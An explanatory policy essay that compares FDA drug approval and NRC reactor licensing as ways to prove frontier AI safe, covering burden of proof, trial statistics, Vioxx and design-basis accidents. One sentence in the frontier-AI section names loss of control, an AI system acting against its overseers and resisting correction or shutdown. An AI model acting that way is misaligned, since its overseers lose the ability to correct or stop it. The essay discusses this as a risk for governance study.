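# Proving safety by outcome or by engineering: drug approval, nuclear licensing and frontier AI

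## Two ways to show that a dangerous product is safe enough

Safety regulation is the law on which hazardous products and activities are allowed, and on what conditions. Companies can sell most goods without prior approval, and regulators or courts intervene later if something goes wrong. Medicines and nuclear power plants are exceptions, because a company generally needs permission before selling a new drug or starting a reactor.

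No company can guarantee that its drug will never kill anyone, or that its reactor will never melt down. The regulator still has to decide whether to approve the product, and refusing also does harm, because patients go without a treatment or a country goes without the power. So regulators ask for evidence that the product is safe enough, which the drug and nuclear industries provide in different ways.

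Outcome evidence is evidence of safety that comes from observing what happens when people use a product, whether or not anyone understands how it works. For example, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, though researchers still disagree about how it stabilizes mood. The case for prescribing it is based on how often patients who took it relapsed and at what dose it became toxic.

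Engineering assurance is evidence of safety from analysing a known design, its margins, its backups and the ways it can fail. A new type of reactor has no operating record when its designer asks for permission to build the first one, and nobody proposes to measure its failure rate by running hundreds of them until they fail. So engineers calculate how hot the fuel will get if a coolant pipe breaks, how much hotter it could get before melting, and what happens if the emergency pump fails to start.

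The drug and nuclear industries both use outcome evidence and engineering assurance. Drug companies study toxicity in animals before they give a compound to people, and reactor engineers rely on long experience with valves and pumps. The industries differ in which one mainly decides approval. Outcome evidence works when the harm is common enough to show up in a trial and limited enough for society to tolerate while the data are collected. Engineering assurance depends on people understanding the design well enough to predict how it will fail.

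### Three things called regulating by outcome

Lawyers and economists use "regulating by outcome" in at least three senses, and only one involves outcome evidence as defined above. In that sense, a regulator looks at what a product did to a limited number of people, then decides whether everyone else may have it.

In another sense, the law sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Lawyers call this performance-based regulation, in contrast to prescriptive regulation, which tells a firm what to do. The standard example is an emissions limit, which caps a factory's pollution without specifying how to stay under the cap. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, law professor Cary Coglianese (2017) found that nearly everyone praised such rules, but largely for theoretical reasons. He argued that they work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor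 the performance they require.

His shorter essay, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), gives three examples. Volkswagen used the freedom that the rule gave it to evade American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. American regulators once required child-resistant medicine containers, which adults also found hard to open. Many frustrated adults left the bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning. The first air bag test used crash dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. Volkswagen cheated, but the makers of the containers and air bags complied with tests that were incomplete.

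The label "performance-based" is itself slippery. As the National Academies' *Performance-Based Safety Regulation* notes, people use it both for rules that mandate outcomes and for rules that require a firm to run an internal system for managing risk. (The National Academies are a body of scientists and engineers that advises the American government.) Coglianese calls the latter management-based regulation. The firm must identify its own hazards, write a plan to control them, carry the plan out and keep revising it, while the regulator inspects the plan and the records. The report from the same project, the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, sorts the possibilities by asking whether a rule specifies means or ends, and whether it concerns one particular source of risk or the catastrophe as a whole. That gives four types of rule:

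| | The rule specifies means | The rule specifies ends |
|---|---|---|
| **One source of risk** | Prescriptive: treat framing timber with preservative | Performance-based: emit less than a stated amount |
| **The accident as a whole** | Management-based: analyse your hazards, and write and revise a safety plan | General duty or liability: avoid the accident, or pay for it |

Some evidence supports management-based rules. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites lower toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food processors had to adopt hazard plans. These harms are frequent enough for researchers to count before and after a rule. The National Academies warn that the effect of regulation on catastrophes in high-hazard industries is difficult to measure. Management-based rules also prove something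 narrower than the other arrangements do. They can show that a firm has looked for hazards in an orderly way, but its product may still be dangerous.

The remaining sense of regulating by outcome is liability, under which a firm may do as it sees fit but pays if it hurts someone. This is attractive because the firm usually knows its own product better than any official does. The standard analysis is by the economist Steven Shavell. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the full harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. His formal treatment, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither tool alone reduces risk by the right amount and that using both is generally better.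 The regulator lacks information, and the firm discounts harms for which it will never fully pay.

A firm's ability to pay matters most for disasters. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million. A purely self-interested owner would refuse to spend $2 million to remove the danger. Larger damages awards would not change the firm's expected loss.

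### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building reform became a textbook case of a performance-based rule backed by liability. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how the Building Act 1991 replaced a prescriptive system with a code that stated what a building had to achieve. Builders could depart from the approved methods if comparisons, tests and expert advice showed that an alternative would meet the code. The government wanted innovation and cheaper construction, and it began the review that led to the reform in 1982, nine years before the Act.

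From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand. It had no eaves, a continuous outer skin of plaster or fibre cement, and often no drainage gap behind the skin. From 1995 builders often used untreated timber for the frames. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its heavy rain often comes with wind that drives water into cracks. Water got in, could not drain out, and rotted the frames. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings were affected. Using a consensus figure of 42,000, it put the cost of repair at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices.

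*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) attributes this to separate choices, made at different times for different reasons, that gradually removed a building's protections against water. Eaves would have kept some of the rain off, a cavity would have drained what got through, and treated timber would have resisted the rest for longer. The choices seem to have been based on how buildings were expected to perform, with little physical testing. Even people who objected at the time did not see how the failure of one component could cause the whole building to fail.

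Liability did not make up for the scheme's failings, because the builders and architects had traded as limited companies, and many of those companies no longer existed by the time the frames rotted. The law made everyone at fault jointly liable, so whoever remained, usually the local council that had approved the building, had to cover the shares of those who had gone. The government eventually offered to pay a quarter of the approved repair costs, with a participating council paying another quarter, if the owner gave up the right to sue them, so much of the bill went to taxpayers who had no part in constructing or approving the buildings.

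Commentators disagree about how much the performance-based code was to blame. Layton points out that the NZ$11.3 billion is the cost of repairs, and that nobody had weighed it against the benefits of freer building. According to Zuccollo and Hensen, his net cost is about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms after adjusting for inflation, timing and what would have happened anyway, and a productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year would have offset it. A writer in the trade magazine Building Today goes further and claims that no leaky building complied with the code. Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the regime demonstrably failed, though its 2004 replacement was a more conservative performance-based regime.

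If the trade magazine is right, the code was fairly sound but the checking was poor. A rule requiring walls to keep water out does not provide a way to establish, on the day of approval, that they will. New Zealand's councils approved the buildings with no outcome evidence, because the houses were new, and apparently with little engineering assurance, because nobody had worked through how the parts would fail together.

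### Burden and standard of proof

Regulation before the fact, such as drug approval, sets conditions that a firm must meet before it may act. Regulation after the fact responds to harm through lawsuits, fines or forced recalls. Performance-based rules can work either way, since an inspector can test a car before it goes on sale or measure a chimney's emissions while the factory runs. When nobody can undo or compensate the harm, only regulation before the fact protects the victims, although the threat of a later penalty may still make a firm more careful.

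Any safety decision made before a product is released has to allow for inconclusive evidence. The burden of proof determines whether the developer or the regulator loses in that case. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. People often confuse the two, and a small example shows why they should be kept separate.

Suppose the law allows a product only if it seriously injures fewer than one user in a thousand. A developer tries it on 1,000 people and none is seriously injured. This is encouraging, but a product twice as dangerous as the law allows would still produce no serious injuries in a trial of this size about one time in seven. The same result can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. The regulator refuses permission if the developer must show that the injury rate is under the limit, but the product goes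 on sale if the regulator must show that the rate is over it.

The standard of proof can also change while the burden stays on the developer. The regulator might require a trial so large that a product exactly at the limit would have had a 95 per cent chance of injuring at least one person in it. An injury-free trial then needs about 3,000 people, or about 4,600 if the required chance is 99 per cent. A stricter standard protects the public here because the developer has to meet it. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, a stricter standard would protect the developer by making any product harder to stop.

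According to Coglianese, performance-based rules can work quite differently depending on, among other things, who bears this burden. Nuclear regulation puts it on the developer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports a proposal to apply the same principle to AI. The proposal, called "affirmative safety", would require developers to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed in advance. New Zealand's experience suggests that assigning the burden is not enough by itself. Builders there formally had to show that an unusual design would meet the code, but in practice an expectation that it would do so seems to have been enough.

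### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. People can use a general-purpose model for many tasks, such as writing, programming and research, including some its developer never planned. Hatz, following earlier work by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, reserves the term "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. A definition by capability alone is more useful here, because whether a given model is dangerous is what someone has to prove. The harms at issue are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person uses a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon or to attack computer systems. In loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot correct or stop it. AI also causes other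 harms, including discrimination in hiring and accidents with self-driving cars, but those happen often enough, and on a small enough scale, for a regulator to learn from cases.

There are early reasons to doubt that either kind of proof will work for AI. Coglianese and Crum think an AI-assisted car brake can reasonably face the same test as any other brake, but they expect performance tests to be much harder for general-purpose models, because their uses vary too widely. They favour management-based rules instead. *When Code Isn’t Law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2024) argues that proof by engineering is difficult too, because nobody can directly analyse or specify a system built by deep learning, the technique behind current models. The system's behaviour emerges from training rather than from an engineer's design.

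An AI developer might still be able to supply outcome evidence, as a drug company does, engineering assurance, as a reactor designer does, or a workable mixture of the two. If it can supply neither, then either the developer has to wait or the public has to live with the risk while the evidence remains inconclusive. If the developer should wait, it matters whether competing companies would do so voluntarily or only when the law requires a licence.

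## How medicines are approved on the evidence of outcomes

In the United States, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine. Congress placed that burden of proof on companies in two laws, passed in 1938 after a mass poisoning and in 1962 after a wave of birth defects. Other rich countries have similar systems, but this section describes the American one.

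### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had until then taken mostly as tablets or powder. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavour, smell and appearance but never tested whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

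The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. However, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA stepped in. Officials who were undecided had to act to stop the drug, so part of the burden lay with the regulator.

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women, often for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, most visibly of the arms and legs, in about 10,000 babies. American pharmacies never sold it, because Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the application, kept sending it back as incomplete. She thought the evidence of safety was poor, and she was worried about reports of nerve damage in adults. She did not know about the birth defects, which came to light only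 in late 1961.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, whereas before they could sell it if the agency did not reach a decision. They also had to show that the drug worked. This requirement did not address the problem with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It came from Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier hearings on drug prices and advertising, but gained enough votes to pass only after thalidomide.

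The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that this means "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including studies in patients, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. Congress also made the FDA apply the new test to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on safety alone. Outside experts reviewed about 3,400 products, and the FDA eventually found that just over 1,000 did not work.

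All drugs have adverse effects, so the FDA judges a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label directs. Safety therefore depends partly on effectiveness, and a drug with no benefit cannot be safe by this definition, even if its side effects are mild.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Drug approval is the standard example of approval regulation, which *An FDA for AI?* (Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, 2024) describes as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse the next step based on the results. The first step the FDA can refuse is the first human trial. The company gives the FDA its results from animals, its manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics board agrees.

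Human testing then usually goes through three phases. The participant numbers below are rough FDA figures, and the success rates come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, published in 2021 by the trade association BIO and two data companies.

| Stage | People tested | Main question | Share of programmes that went on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | 52.0% |
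| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | 28.9% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative, and what harms appear? | 57.8% |
| FDA review | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 90.6% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9 per cent, so about one programme in thirteen got from phase I to approval. Estimates vary with the method and the years covered. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) found 13.8 per cent for 2000 to 2015. In BIO's figures, the FDA eventually approved about nine in ten of the drugs that reached it. Most unsuccessful drugs fail before then, because companies know what evidence the agency will require and abandon drugs that are unlikely to provide it.

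After phase III, the company sends the FDA a dossier covering the animal studies, human trials, manufacturing process and proposed label. FDA statisticians often rerun the analysis from the patient data, and inspectors visit factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application for review, or within six if the drug would be a major advance.

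The reviewers then weigh benefit against risk, without a fixed formula. Oncologists routinely use drugs that make patients seriously ill, because untreated cancer is worse, but regulators would not approve a hay fever tablet with the same side effects. According to the FDA, a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit.

Approval covers a particular use, and the label states the disease, the dose, the known side effects and the people who should not take the drug. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes. The company must report side effects discovered later, and the FDA can require further studies as a condition of approval.

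### Why a trial can replace knowledge of the mechanism

Patients often recover on their own, or feel better because somebody is looking after them. Doctors who believe in a treatment may also see improvement that is not there. FDA regulations therefore require studies that can separate the effect of a drug from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation".

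A randomized trial uses chance to form comparable groups of patients. Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 patients to a new drug or to a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. Chance will spread the older patients, the sicker patients and the heavy smokers roughly evenly between the two groups. It will also spread causes of illness that nobody has discovered yet, which researchers could not balance by deliberate matching. If neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, their hopes should not favour either group. If one group then does much better, the only remaining explanations are the drug and luck, and statisticians can calculate how often luck alone would produce such a gap.

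This reasoning does not depend on knowing how the drug works. That is sometimes an advantage, because a convincing explanation of why a drug should help can be wrong. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors prescribed them widely. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared them with placebo in about 1,500 patients, 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

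A trial measures the average effect in the people who enrolled, for as long as the researchers followed them. Companies usually size trials to detect a benefit, and a trial of a few thousand people provides little evidence about a harm that affects one user in ten thousand.

### How often a useless drug gets through

Regulators limit the chance that a drug with no effect will pass a trial by luck. This chance is called the significance level, and the FDA describes a one-sided level of 2.5 per cent, or 1 in 40, as common. "One-sided" means that it counts only lucky results in the drug's favour.

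If a useless drug has to pass two independent trials, its chance of passing both is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, both senior FDA officials at the time, write that a second trial cuts the false positives among 10,000 useless drugs from 250 to about 6.

The 1 in 1,600 figure holds only if the company runs exactly two trials and they are independent. A company that ran five trials of a useless drug would have about a 1 in 170 chance of at least two passing, and could then report only the ones that passed. This is why the FDA considers all the relevant trials, including the failures. It also warns that two trials with identical designs may share a flaw, so two trials with different designs can be more persuasive.

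A second trial also rejects more drugs that work. If such a drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial, it has an 81 per cent chance of passing both. Whether the extra protection is worth losing these drugs depends on how many of the drugs tested work. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 drugs on the same assumptions.

| Drugs that work, out of 1,000 | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of all that pass |
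|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

If only one in ten of the drugs tested works, and drugs are approved on a single trial at the usual significance level, a fifth of the approved drugs will be useless. If half of the drugs tested work, the share falls below 3 per cent. A single trial is therefore more trustworthy when there is already good reason to expect the drug to work, such as a well-understood mechanism or good results from a related drug. The dispute over the FDA's recent changes is largely about how much the odds that a tested drug works have improved.

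### One pivotal trial as the default

For decades the FDA read the 1962 law as generally requiring two trials. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one adequate trial plus "confirmatory evidence", meaning other evidence that supports the same conclusion. Cancer researchers were already used to a single trial. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes a drug developer who argued with a colleague in the 1990s about how many trials were needed and has never run two for an approval since. The practice has now spread well beyond cancer. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals most often relied on one study.

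In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They argued that two trials made sense when companies tested substances they barely understood, but that companies now study in detail how a drug works and can measure its effect on the body's chemistry. A pivotal trial, the kind on which approval mainly rests, costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They also thought reviewers would do better to examine one trial closely, because even four trials can mislead if the control group receives an outdated treatment or the company chooses its analysis after seeing the data.

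Prasad and Makary kept the option of asking for a second trial, for example when a drug's mechanism is vague, when the measured outcome is short-lived or indirect, or when the trial has a defect. Their favourite example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug whose effect was so large that it shows up in national death rates. But such a drug would have passed a second trial easily, and second trials matter most for drugs with modest effects, where a real benefit is hard to tell from chance. Companies also know a good deal about a drug's mechanism by the time they start phase III, yet BIO's figures show that about four in ten programmes stopped there, some for commercial reasons.

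European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* quotes Deva Puranam, a former head of quality investigations at the drug company Viatris, who feared that regulators relying on a single trial would mistake outliers for breakthroughs. He would accept a single trial if it were larger, more diverse and more rigorous, and he wanted enforceable studies after approval. The same article reports that the FDA had refused that month to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because of the comparison vaccine in its trial, then reversed itself a week later. If approval depends on one trial, a company especially needs to know beforehand which designs the agency will accept.

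The policy's legal status was unclear because it was announced in a journal, and both authors soon left the agency, Prasad at the end of April and Makary in May. In June the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance on substantial evidence, which explains how companies in any disease area can rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence. Such evidence may come from related diseases, similar drugs, or what happens to untreated patients. The weaker the confirmatory evidence is, the more persuasive the trial has to be.

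Lawyers disagree about whether the draft makes one trial the default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says it does, and suggests that the FDA might now have to justify asking for a second. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) notes that the draft makes one trial a routine route but doesn't explicitly endorse a default. Mondaq's reading fits the text better, because the draft still lets FDA reviewers recommend more than one trial. Under either reading the company must prove that its drug works, but if Arnold & Porter is right, the FDA would have to justify a stricter standard of proof.

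The change was not final in late August 2026, when the FDA listed the guidance as a draft and "not for implementation". The FDA notice announcing the guidance also describes it as non-binding. The agency has since changed leaders again. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that the government named Sara Brenner acting commissioner at the start of December, when Kyle Diamantas, Makary's successor, was about to leave.

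### A plausible mechanism for very rare diseases

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a dangerous metabolic disorder using a gene-editing therapy they designed for his mutation. Nobody can run a randomized trial of a treatment made for one child. Prasad and Makary proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such cases in November 2025, and the FDA published draft guidance on it in February 2026.

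A company using this route starts by identifying the abnormality that causes the disease. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), this must be a specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault with a clear link to the illness, and the therapy must act directly on the underlying biology. In Prasad and Makary's original version, which Arnold & Porter summarizes, the company also shows that the treatment reached its target, that doctors know how the disease progresses without treatment, and that the patient improved. Knowing how the disease progresses helps in judging the result, because one child's recovery is quite informative if untreated children always get worse.

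This combines engineering assurance with outcome evidence. Knowing the fault and the repair partly replaces a control group, but the patient still has to get better. The heart drugs of the 1980s also did what they were designed to do, which is a reason for caution. A similar surprise is less likely with a genetic disease that has one known cause, though an edit in the wrong place could still do harm that treating a handful of patients would not reveal.

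The FDA has not created a separate legal standard for these treatments. Mondaq's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the agency's guidance as a way to meet the existing requirement for substantial evidence, mainly for gene-editing and RNA-based therapies for severe rare diseases. The guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), was still a draft in June. In a letter to Congress that summer, Diamantas wrote that the 2025 article had not communicated FDA policy, but that the draft had gone through the agency's normal review. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* reports that the letter also disowned an article on cancer cell therapies, but does not report a similar statement about the one-trial article.

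### Vioxx and the evidence after approval

The painkiller Vioxx is a hard test of approval based on outcomes, because its maker, Merck, did run randomized trials. When the FDA approved the drug in May 1999, about 5,000 people had taken it in trials, and the data did not show an increased risk of heart attack.

Merck then compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The results, released in 2000, showed that patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems, which was the drug's selling point. They also had 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group, though the published article included only 17 of the 20. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation.

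Some knowledge of mechanism would have helped here. Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues had already found that drugs of this type suppress a substance that stops blood from clotting, but not another that makes it clot. That was a reason to suspect Vioxx but didn't prove it was harmful, and the drug stayed on sale. The FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to agree on new label wording about heart risks.

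The answer came from a trial designed to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Merck gave about 2,600 people either the drug or a placebo. In the Vioxx group, 46 people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. That is roughly one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

Individual doctors could hardly have noticed an increase of that size, because many older patients have heart attacks anyway. But David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They applied the relative risks from trials to the number of people with prescriptions, so their estimate is much less certain than the trial results, though even a fraction of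 that many cases would be a disaster. Merck eventually agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales at their peak, to settle most of the American lawsuits.

Uncertainty about Vioxx counted against Merck before approval but in its favour afterwards, because nothing would then be done until somebody showed that the drug was dangerous. The FDA also had little power to order a new trial or a label change once a drug was on the market, until Congress gave it stronger powers over both in 2007.

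Those powers have not ensured that companies finish the studies. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg (2014) followed up the 20 new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The agency had asked for 85 further studies, and by 2013 the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments. Some of the rest may not have been overdue, since some studies take many years. The drugs approved through the FDA's faster route had the least evidence at the start. A median of 104 patients had taken them in the main trials of effectiveness, compared with 580 for drugs approved the ordinary way.

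Even after a study is completed, regulators may take a long time to act on it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, mainly on one trial of 463 women, and required another trial to confirm the benefit. The second trial, of about 1,700 women, found no benefit in 2019. The company contested the withdrawal of the drug's approval, and the FDA did not withdraw it until 2023, twelve years after granting it.

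Prasad and Makary paired the one-trial default with a plan to collect better data on drugs after approval. If the agency asks for less evidence before approval, it will depend more on studies done afterward, which have been the weakest part of the system.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring strict proof also harms patients, who go without a drug that works while its maker collects the evidence. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a two-year delay leads to 20,000 deaths. Nobody can identify the patients who died because of the delay, but the victims of a bad approval can be identified and can take legal action, so officials have reason to fear approving too many drugs more than approving too few.

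In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of about 42 new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the law for the fall, and he found little sign that it had reduced the proportion of new drugs that did not work. He estimated that the law harmed consumers about as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all their prescription drugs.

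Critics point out that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962 and that it also fell in other countries. It is also hard to know how many of the missing drugs would have been useful, since roughly three in ten of the older products failed the FDA's later review. Peltzman was probably right that the law slowed innovation, but his figures are much less reliable as an estimate of how many useful drugs patients lost.

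A later group of economists replied to the argument by asking how strict the test ought to be for each disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat treat approval as a choice between two mistakes. A regulator may approve a useless drug, which exposes patients to side effects for nothing, or reject one that works. If *p* is the probability that the drug works, the expected harm is roughly:

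(1 − *p*) × chance of passing a useless drug × harm of approving it + *p* × chance of failing a working drug × harm of rejecting it

For a trial of a given size, reducing the chance of approving a useless drug raises the chance of rejecting a good one. Suppose 1,000 drugs, half of which work, each go through a trial that detects 80 per cent of working drugs and passes 2.5 per cent of useless ones, the usual limit. About 12 useless drugs would pass and 100 good ones would be missed. Raising the limit to 25 per cent, with the same number of patients, would let through 125 useless drugs but miss only about 8 good ones. That would be a terrible trade-off for a mild illness, but many people would accept it for a cancer that kills most patients within a year.

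Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used American data on death and disability to assign values to the harms, then looked for the significance level and trial size with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which has few effective treatments, the best significance level was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times as lenient as the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, which means the usual standard was too lax for that disease.

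These numbers depend on judgements about how bad side effects are and how often new drugs work. They also leave out how companies would respond. If the FDA accepted a 25 per cent level for pancreatic cancer, companies would have more reason to test drugs that were unlikely to work, and the share of tested drugs that work would fall. Patients might also be unwilling to join another trial once a drug was on the market, which would make a mistaken approval harder to discover. Even so, nobody has a good reason to think that 2.5 per cent is right for every disease.

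The FDA has partly accepted it. In its June draft, the FDA says it may expect a stricter level when earlier evidence for a drug is weak, and may be flexible in some settings, especially for life-threatening diseases with no satisfactory treatment. It adds that many patients with such diseases are willing to accept less certainty for earlier access. Arnold & Porter suggested that companies ask the agency for examples of when it would apply a looser or stricter level.

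## How nuclear plants are licensed on the evidence of design

Building or running a civilian power reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over safety regulation in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The applicant has the burden of proof and must persuade the NRC that a serious accident is very unlikely and that the plant would contain most such accidents if they happened.

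### What "adequate protection" requires

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to ensure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The agency's regulations require "reasonable assurance" of this before it grants a licence, but neither phrase is defined numerically.

Both phrases allow for some risk. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulators, quoted the regulator's statement that it did not claim assurance "as an absolute". A year later the same court refused to make the owner of a Virginia plant near a geological fault prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt. According to an American Nuclear Society article, William Ostendorff, then an NRC commissioner, concluded from the law and the court cases that adequate protection does not mean "zero risk" and that the NRC can decide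 what is adequate case by case.

The leading decision on cost is the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), which concerned "backfitting", or changing a plant that already has a licence. The court held that the Atomic Energy Act obliges the NRC to require whatever is needed for adequate protection, without considering cost. The NRC may weigh costs against benefits only when it requires improvements beyond that level. The court threw out the NRC's backfitting rule because it would have let cost influence what counted as adequate.

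The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, but a country's need for electricity does not lower the protection that a reactor must provide. It is hard to tell how strictly the NRC follows this rule. The judges acknowledged that the word "adequate" implies some discretion, and because the NRC has never quantified adequate protection, it can change the level it requires without anyone outside the agency noticing.

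### The accidents that a reactor must survive

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Its control rods can stop that reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. A large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown, and roughly 40 an hour later. Without cooling, the fuel would eventually melt and release radioactive material, so much of reactor safety consists of keeping the fuel under water.

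The first regulators had almost no accidents to learn from, so they imagined the worst ones they considered realistic and asked designers to prove that the plant would survive them without harming the public. Engineers call these design-basis accidents. For water-cooled reactors, the most demanding is a sudden loss of coolant. The analysis assumes that the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks in two and that the plant loses its outside electricity supply at the same time. Emergency pumps, powered by the plant's own diesel generators, then have to refill the reactor before the fuel overheats.

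The NRC's rules require this calculation to show that the metal tubes holding the fuel stay below 1,204°C, because at higher temperatures the metal reacts rapidly with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. The fuel inside the tubes melts at about 2,800°C. The safety margin is the gap between the conditions a part is expected to face and the conditions that would destroy it. The traditional method adds to this margin with pessimistic assumptions, for example that the fuel gives off 20 per cent more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate.

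These calculations are only as good as the experiments behind them. When researchers tested a scaled-down cooling system in the early 1970s, the emergency water flowed straight out through the broken pipe. The Atomic Energy Commission at first concealed the results, hoping that further research would contradict them. After long public hearings it adopted stricter rules, and some older plants needed expensive upgrades.

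The analysis must also assume the failure of whichever single piece of emergency equipment would make the accident worst. Under this rule, known as the single-failure criterion, a plant that needs one emergency pump must have at least two. Some designs include more backups, such as the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point in England, which have four sets of emergency cooling equipment. If one set loses its water through the broken pipe, another fails and a third is out of service for repairs, the fourth can still cool the fuel.

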